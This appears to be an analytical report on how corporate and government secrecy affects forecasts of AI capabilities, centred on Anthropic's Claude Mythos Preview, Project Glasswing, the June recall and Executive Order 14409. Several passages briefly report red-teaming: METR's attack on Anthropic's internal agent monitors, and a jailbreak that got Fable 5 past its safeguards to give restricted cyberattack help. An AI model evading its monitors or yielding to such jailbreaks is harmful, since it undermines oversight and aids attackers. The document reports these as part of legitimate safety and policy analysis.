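Access to secrets helps most when the secret is a direct observation of what is being forecast. Satellite photographs did much to end the mistaken American belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union. In 1964 American officials announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it happened, after satellites had photographed the test site. Access should also help when the outcome depends on a decision that a few people have already made in private.

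Access to secrets helps much less when the secret is only one of several things that matter. Groves knew who controlled the world's uranium mines, but the date of the Soviet bomb also depended on undiscovered ore, spies and how much Stalin would sacrifice. For the same reason, an AI company's unpublished test results are of limited use in predicting future systems.

For political questions that play out in public over several months, the tournament suggests that combining forecasts well improves accuracy more than a security clearance does. Over longer periods, how much expertise helps depends on the subject. *Long range subjective probability* examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The study did not test access to secrets,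 so it doesn't show whether a clearance would have improved the specialists' forecasts.

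## What do AI companies know about their models that outsiders do not?

In the nuclear cases, access to secret information helped most when insiders had directly observed the thing they were forecasting. AI companies can observe their own models whenever they like. They know what they used to build a model and how it performed on unpublished tests, and their staff may use it for months before anyone else can.

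The best measure of how much AI companies share is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked whether 13 companies had published each of 100 pieces of information about their main models and how they run them. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

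That drop exaggerates the growth in secrecy, because the researchers wrote 55 new questions, made some of the old ones stricter and kept only nine as they were. Falling cooperation is better evidence. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did.

IBM scored 95, which shows that a developer can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

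### Training data and computing power

Companies are especially secretive about what goes into a model. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Most companies also say little about training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model, which forecasters need to work out how quickly developers are scaling up.

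Outsiders can estimate some of what AI companies know about their models. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Hans Kristensen could check his warhead estimates because the Pentagon eventually published the real number, but AI companies seldom publish theirs. At least one company has become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that training its model took about 6 × 10²³ calculations, along with the energy used, but in 2025 it disclosed neither figure.

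Training data affects how dangerous a model is as well as how capable it is. Developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering out material about them, so knowing what a company had filtered would give outsiders a good clue about whether its model could help make a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf's objection to Anthropic's nuclear safeguard also depended on what the company had filtered, which outsiders did not know.

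### Test results and internal use

Most companies publish test results, but usually without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company in the index adequately reports how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the answers will score too well, so this omission tends to make outsiders overestimate what models can do.

Outsiders don't know how many failed or alarming tests AI companies have had, so they can't work out what share was published. They occasionally get a glimpse. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic apparently hadn't known about, so the company's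 files would not have revealed them beforehand.

Outsiders learn how AI companies use their own models internally mainly from scattered remarks in company documents. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of that model's development, and that the model made them about four times as productive on average.

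If that figure is right, forecasters who didn't know it would probably have expected the next models too late. The figure doesn't mean that research went four times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how long internal models work without a person steering them, or how many of their changes to training code a human checks. Developers have no standard way of reporting either. California's SB 53 requires them to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but doesn't specify which facts about that use to include or publish.

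### How far ahead are the internal models?

Companies rarely announce when they finish training a model, so the few known dates have to do a lot of work:

| Model | Existed by | Public release | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024 | June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| Claude model behind the 3SUM proof | Early October 2026 | Not known | Probably over a month |
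| Claude model behind the 3-SAT proof | Mid-October 2026 | Not known | Probably about a month or more |

The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wide because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, but didn't make clear which of the model's two versions he meant.

The last two rows concern proofs by unnamed internal models. Claude Fable 5.2 is the strongest candidate for a public version of either model. It took first place in an independent ranking in the second week of November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). If Anthropic hasn't released these models at all, the gaps are longer.

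A gap in dates can also overstate the lead. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4, so for much of those seven months OpenAI didn't have the finished product either. The lead shrinks each time a company releases a model.

A leading company's best internal model is usually three to six months ahead of its best public one, though this is only a reasonable guess from a few cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from January 2026 the best downloadable models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. So the public may be about as far behind the companies' staff as users of downloadable models are behind paying customers of closed models.

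The difference in ability between companies' internal and public models may grow even if the delay before release stays the same. If AI doubles the pace of AI research, a four-month delay will hide as much progress as an eight-month delay did before.

### What a published proof reveals

In the autumn of 2026 companies gave outsiders an unusual look at their unreleased models by publishing mathematics.

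The first result concerned two standard problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take time proportional to n² and n³ respectively, where n is the number of items. Most experts believed, on thin evidence, that nobody could lower those exponents. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a draft from about 2024 in which the writer's main reason for believing this about 3SUM was that many people had tried and failed.

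On 5 October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) lowered the running-time exponents for the two problems to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the time even on generous assumptions, but it refuted the hypotheses that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Virginia Vassilevska Williams and her co-author Josh Alman then simplified and strengthened.

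Three weeks later, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and credited "an internal research Claude model". The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. It claims that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of values. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that OpenAI announced its own refutation on the same day as Anthropic, and dates the core discovery to 16 October, ten days before the announcements.

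Then in December Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains that the longer one, 191 pages, proved a case of a 1984 conjecture about number systems in which whole numbers can break down into primes in more than one way. Mathematicians had settled the case for the prime 3 in 1971 but had not been able to settle the case for 5. DeepMind used an unreleased version of Gemini 4, with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

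Each proof shows that by a certain date a company had a system able to produce it, but not how many other problems the system failed to solve, what the attempt cost or how much people helped. Companies have little reason to publish the failures, so outsiders who judge internal models by their proofs will tend to overestimate how reliable the models are.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the success came from a better model. DeepMind ran Gemini 4 inside Cogentic. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes Cogentic as a multi-agent system, in which many copies of a model work on a problem together. The public version of Gemini 4 might have done well in the same system.

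Williams tested this for 3SUM. She and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried the same approach as the internal model years earlier but given up, and she still had his notes from 2023. She gave the notes and two published papers to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model produced the missing part of the proof with two prompts, Fable 5.1 in about 50 minutes. Without the notes, neither model completed even the first step in three tries.

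She ran the successful version only once on each model, and she already knew which papers to attach. Still, her results suggest that the internal model was better at finding the right approach but that public models could carry it out. If that holds in other fields, an expert with a public model may already be able to do some of what an internal model does alone. Outsiders assessing the danger of public models should therefore test them both with and without expert help.

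### Will companies keep their best models to themselves?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. When asked whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, 20 clearly addressed the question. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that it would vary by company.

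| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews mentioning it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept internal | Release would help rivals | 12 |
| Kept internal | Computing power is worth more in the company's own research | 10 |
| Kept internal | Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Released | Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Released | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Released | Some companies' culture or business favours openness | 6 |
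| Released | Customers would find uses that the company couldn't | 4 |
| Released | The secret would get out anyway | 3 |

The argument about computing power is the most interesting because it doesn't assume that companies want secrecy. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, a company would be foolish to sell the computing to customers for much less than $1 million. A startup founder replied, in effect, that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue.

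Interviewees also expected insiders to leak milestones and thought a culture of boasting would make secrets hard to keep. A few said secrecy could fail through staff changing jobs, espionage or rivals making the same discovery. The 3-SAT result, which OpenAI and Anthropic announced together, is consistent with rivals making the same discovery.

Two interviewees said that a company's decision to hold back its models for a research advantage would itself be a milestone. Georgy Flerov similarly inferred from the absence of published fission papers that the research had become secret.

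These interviews are better evidence of what researchers think than of what will happen. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample wasn't random, and Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to sort the answers into categories. The choice between internal and public models was also too simple. One student predicted that companies would keep their strongest model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it, meaning trained on its output. Companies can also restrict a model to vetted users, as OpenAI did with its cybersecurity model in November 2026.

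### Reasons to hide and reasons to boast

AI companies have reasons to play down danger when dealing with regulators and customers. Charnock and colleagues note that a company could attract unwelcome attention by admitting that its internal models run with little human oversight. Companies also have reason to hide a sudden shift of computing power to internal work, because rivals would infer that something valuable was under way.

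Labs have the opposite incentive with investors. Some of the sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed said the labs have reason to exaggerate what their models can do. Impressive results probably help with recruitment too, since ambitious researchers want to work with the best models. Interviewees at the labs said the academics who join are often "deep believers" in rapid progress. That could bias the companies' private forecasts upwards, and outsiders who saw those forecasts might trust them too much.

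We should therefore expect companies to be quickest to publish results that impress people without frightening them. Mathematical results are ideal, and the 3-SAT result, announced ten days after its discovery, fits this prediction. Skill at breaking into computers is more awkward to publicize because it both impresses and frightens people. One option is to restrict access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. This reassures regulators while advertising the model's power.

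Outsiders probably overestimate how consistently internal models perform, because they mostly see successes, and underestimate specific dangers that a company has found but not disclosed. Competition also means that some evidence is never gathered. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

### What employees can say

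Employees know much of what companies do not publish, but most are bound by nondisclosure agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after a press report.

General whistleblower laws are of limited use here because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and a model that is good at designing pathogens may not break any law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025), which the state's governor had requested, described "systemic opacity" in the industry and named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to reduce it.

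California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at large AI developers. These companies may not use contracts or retaliation to stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found evidence of the same danger might not qualify. It applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, but not to journalists, so a warning can reach the government without changing what the public believes.

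## What happened when Anthropic called a model too dangerous to release?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, the company gave it to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that look after important software. All of these organisations were supposed to fix their systems before other developers built a similar model.

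OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Outsiders couldn't try Mythos Preview, but they had some evidence. Anthropic described three flaws the model had found and maintainers had already fixed, so experts could inspect them. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

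For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic had written the same text by April. But a hash can't show whether a flaw is serious or how many false alarms the model raised. Anthropic also said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but the public couldn't verify that number in April.

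### The alarmed and the dismissive

The first independent reactions were mostly favourable. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The next day, the columnist Paulo Carvão called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvao, 2026). He attributed the claim about thousands of flaws to Anthropic ("the company says"), so he was relying heavily on its announcement.

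Officials were worried too. On 21 April Kevin Warsh, the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, told senators that the Fed should be forward-looking about models like Mythos, FedScoop reported. In June Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Treasury secretary that deregulation was leaving the financial system dangerously exposed to such models, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026).

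Not every government agency had access to the evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret American networks, was using Mythos Preview. CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks, had received only a briefing. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that some unauthorized people gained access to the model through a contractor.

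The best-known sceptic was the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on 8 June, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. One of his readers pointed out that, without those details, Schneier couldn't know that Mythos wasn't better.

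Later that month, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, was harsher, blaming the government's action against Anthropic on the "ridiculous fear mongering" of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. His remark was about politics, and the quoted part contains no evidence about what the model could do.

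The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, accepted that Mythos was better than the previous generation, but thought that the claims might be exaggerated and that withholding the model had added to the excitement. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic probably picked its three examples to impress. But Anthropic also had a good reason to hide the rest, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers.

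### What independent testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute got access to the model and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It first gave the model puzzles that require breaking into a prepared target and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

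The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to controlling the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

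The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not tell whether it could also attack well-defended ones. The model also had only ten attempts, and its three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

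Mythos Preview had failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. In May the AI Security Institute reported that a later saved version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

Epoch AI combined the results of many cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch also pointed out that some published scores came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one the Glasswing partners had received. People who thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 may have been looking at the weaker version's scores. The institute's April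 figures may have understated the capabilities of the partners' version for the same reason.

Still, Mythos Preview was ahead of publicly available models only briefly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. Yet Anthropic wrote on 22 May that models with similar skills would "soon" be more broadly available, a claim that is partly defensible given the stronger checkpoint.

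The whole field was also moving faster than testers had thought. The institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and the newest models exceeded the earlier projections. So even someone who followed the public tests closely would probably have expected a model like Mythos Preview to arrive later than it did.

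### Counting the flaws

Anthropic published its first detailed count on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and gave these figures:

| Flaws in open-source software, 22 May | Number |
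| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, fixed | 75 |

About 9% of the flaws that people checked were false alarms, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic applied the confirmed share to all 6,202 flaws and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious. This estimate assumes the checked flaws were typical. If the reviewers started with the most promising ones, the true number is lower, but it would have to be much lower for "thousands" to be false.

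Schneier noticed that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and thought there was "something fishy" about the data. One of his commenters calculated a fix rate of 0.3% by dividing the 75 fixes by all 23,019 possible flaws, including those nobody had reported to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

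Schneier had a point, though. Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, which is hard to reconcile with the 14% figure unless most of the reports were very recent. The average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out those that take longer to fix.

Anthropic withheld details because the software industry usually keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix appears. Unlike Restricted Data, this kind of secrecy has an end date, but it means the public record of what a model has found is always some months old.

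Better evidence came from organisations that could publish because they had already fixed the flaws they found. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

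Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack exploits the scheme's mathematics rather than mistakes in code. It effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which reduces an attacker's work by far more than half. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

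Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real signatures at risk. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), even though they had every reason to defend it. As with the 3SUM proof, outsiders can't tell from one success how often the model fails. But people who thought of Mythos Preview as a fast way to find routine bugs had underestimated it.

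### The release and the recall

On 9 June, nine weeks after saying that Mythos Preview was not for the public, Anthropic released a similar model in two forms. The public one, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

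Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order came ten days after Executive Order 14409 had set up voluntary government testing of advanced models.

The government didn't explain its reasons publicly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that even the government's letter to the company gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had received only verbal evidence of it.

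*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive warned officials after the company's researchers got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a security threat. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used the same jailbreak, but couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

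Anthropic gave its fullest account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026). The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

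If Anthropic's tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But officials may have worried that a similar jailbreak might expose the more dangerous abilities that the safeguards were meant to block. One official told Axios, Nolan reports, that rival models were less of a risk because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos. On that view, the Amazon report mattered because it showed that the safeguards could fail. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had worked only on borderline requests, which the company blocked as a precaution, and that nobody had found a method that worked on the dangerous ones. To judge this argument, outsiders would have needed to know the exact method and how it performed on harder tasks.

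The order also cut off some of the people who could have helped. The UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the NSA lost access, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to reverse the decision, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

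On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks.

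### Did Mythos break into nearly every classified system?

During the shutdown, the much more frightening claim that Mythos had hacked the NSA spread online. It began at a public Senate hearing on 11 June titled *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for compulsory testing of new models. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and that he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

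The Economist quoted Warner a few days later. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces how, about a week after that, people on social media turned the quotation into news that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that readers shouldn't take the line literally and that he had been wrong to leave out caveats. He added that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions."

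That was Joshi's guess, but *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems*, in Tom's Hardware, reported it as a fact about the test. The article also dated the test to 11 June and presented it as the missing explanation for the next day's order. The date is almost certainly wrong, because Warner described the test at a hearing scheduled for 10 that morning. The explanation is also doubtful, because Sacks and Anthropic, who disagreed about a good deal, both traced the order to a jailbreak of Fable 5.

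On 23 June an unnamed official gave a milder version in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. American intelligence agencies had tested their own systems with Mythos through Project Glasswing. The model found some flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Defense One reports that an official also told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

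Warner wanted compulsory testing, so a dramatic story helped him, but the correction also deserves some suspicion because the official worked for a government that would rather not advertise weak networks. The NSA declined to comment. The safest reading is that Mythos quickly found real flaws in some secret systems during an authorised test. The only public support for "almost all" and "broke into" is Warner's memory of a conversation. The NSA's test report would presumably show how many systems the testers tried, what access the model started with and how often it got in.

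### Who judged it well?

By late 2026, outsiders knew enough to score most of these judgements. The table includes judgements from June, when several of the sharpest disagreements became public.

| Judgement | Verdict by late 2026 | Fact that would have helped | Who had it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April: thousands of serious flaws | About right | The share that people confirmed | Anthropic, which published it in May |
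| Willison, April: the restriction sounds necessary | Right about the ability; the need is untestable | How soon a rival would catch up | Probably OpenAI |
| Carvão, April: a consequential breakthrough | Right, but the lead was short | The same | Probably OpenAI |
| Schneier, June: no better than other models at finding flaws | Too low, though rivals were close | Which version each test had used | Epoch AI and the testers |
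| Warner, June: broke into almost all classified systems | Probably much too high | The conditions of the test | The NSA |
| Commerce Department, June: a jailbreak serious enough to suspend access | Probably too high | Whether weaker models could do the same | Anyone with the Amazon report |

Warsh and Warren don't appear because they asked for preparation and made no testable prediction. Both were right that the danger deserved attention. LeCun's remark is hard to score for a similar reason, but if he meant that the cyber abilities were imaginary, he was wrong.

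People who took Anthropic's description at face value in April judged the model's capabilities more accurately than the sceptics did, helped by a few results Anthropic had published that experts could check. But they couldn't see how close the competition was. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 by the end of the month, so its staff probably knew on 7 April that Anthropic's lead would be short. Full disclosure by Anthropic would not have revealed this, because the secret was OpenAI's.

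Nobody can directly test whether the restriction was necessary, because that would require going back to April and releasing the model openly. By late 2026, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes, anyone could buy a later model in the same line for about a third of Mythos Preview's price to the partners. But the public version has safeguards that did not exist in April, so its release is poor evidence that Mythos Preview would have been safe to sell without them.

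Secrecy explains the sceptics' mistake less well than it explains Warner's. When Schneier wrote on 8 June, the update he was criticising included Mozilla's figures, and the AI Security Institute had already published its May results. He was right that Anthropic was withholding details and that outsiders should want them, but he also rejected the company's claim, which the public evidence already supported.

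## What changes when governments classify AI tests?

Until the summer of 2026, most of the secrecy around AI came from companies. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that created a classified government test of how well AI models can hack. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its newest models without publicly explaining why.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

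The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing models. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The process measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help make a biological weapon but had weak hacking skills would not qualify. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting White House, CISA and defence officials.

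The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Any public release comes later. Because the order places the 30 days before the partners' access, the government may see a model much earlier than 30 days before general release, which is how some press accounts describe the window.

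Supporters, such as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), say this "early look" makes the government more aware of security risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

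The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. But developers had seen the government shut off Anthropic's models in June, so they had reason to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

### What is classified and what is only unpublished

The order classifies the test and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out in August that the order doesn't classify the framework, which sets out how the voluntary review works. The White House finished the framework on time but didn't release it.

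| Item | Status in late 2026 | Who has seen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order | Public | Anyone |
| Test tasks and threshold | Classified under the order | The NSA and other agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The framework | Unpublished; the government now cites national security | Several agencies; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld | The government and the labs concerned |
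| List of covered models | Unpublished | The government and presumably the developers |

According to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the three companies that saw the draft also sent joint comments on it, asking to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a product) without government interference. The White House agreed, so some of the companies under review helped write the rules. Meta reportedly joined them at a briefing on 4 August, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks*.

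Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights mostly had no such chance. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The groups argued that secrecy helps the biggest labs, because everyone else has to guess what the government will want.

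### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group sued on 1 September, arguing that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which products companies could release.

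Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus found nearly everything of interest in them blacked out. He could learn little more than that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had been part of the discussion (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the government's list of them contains:

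- a seven-page framework dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identified as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages, nearly all of them emails to AI labs, naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The government argued that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security, and that the partners' names came from the labs' confidential customer lists. It also claimed it couldn't separate out any part that was safe to publish. That is hard to believe of the framework, since the order had already told the public the document's purpose and roughly what it would contain. The national security claim is also odd for the emails, which the government had already sent to private companies.

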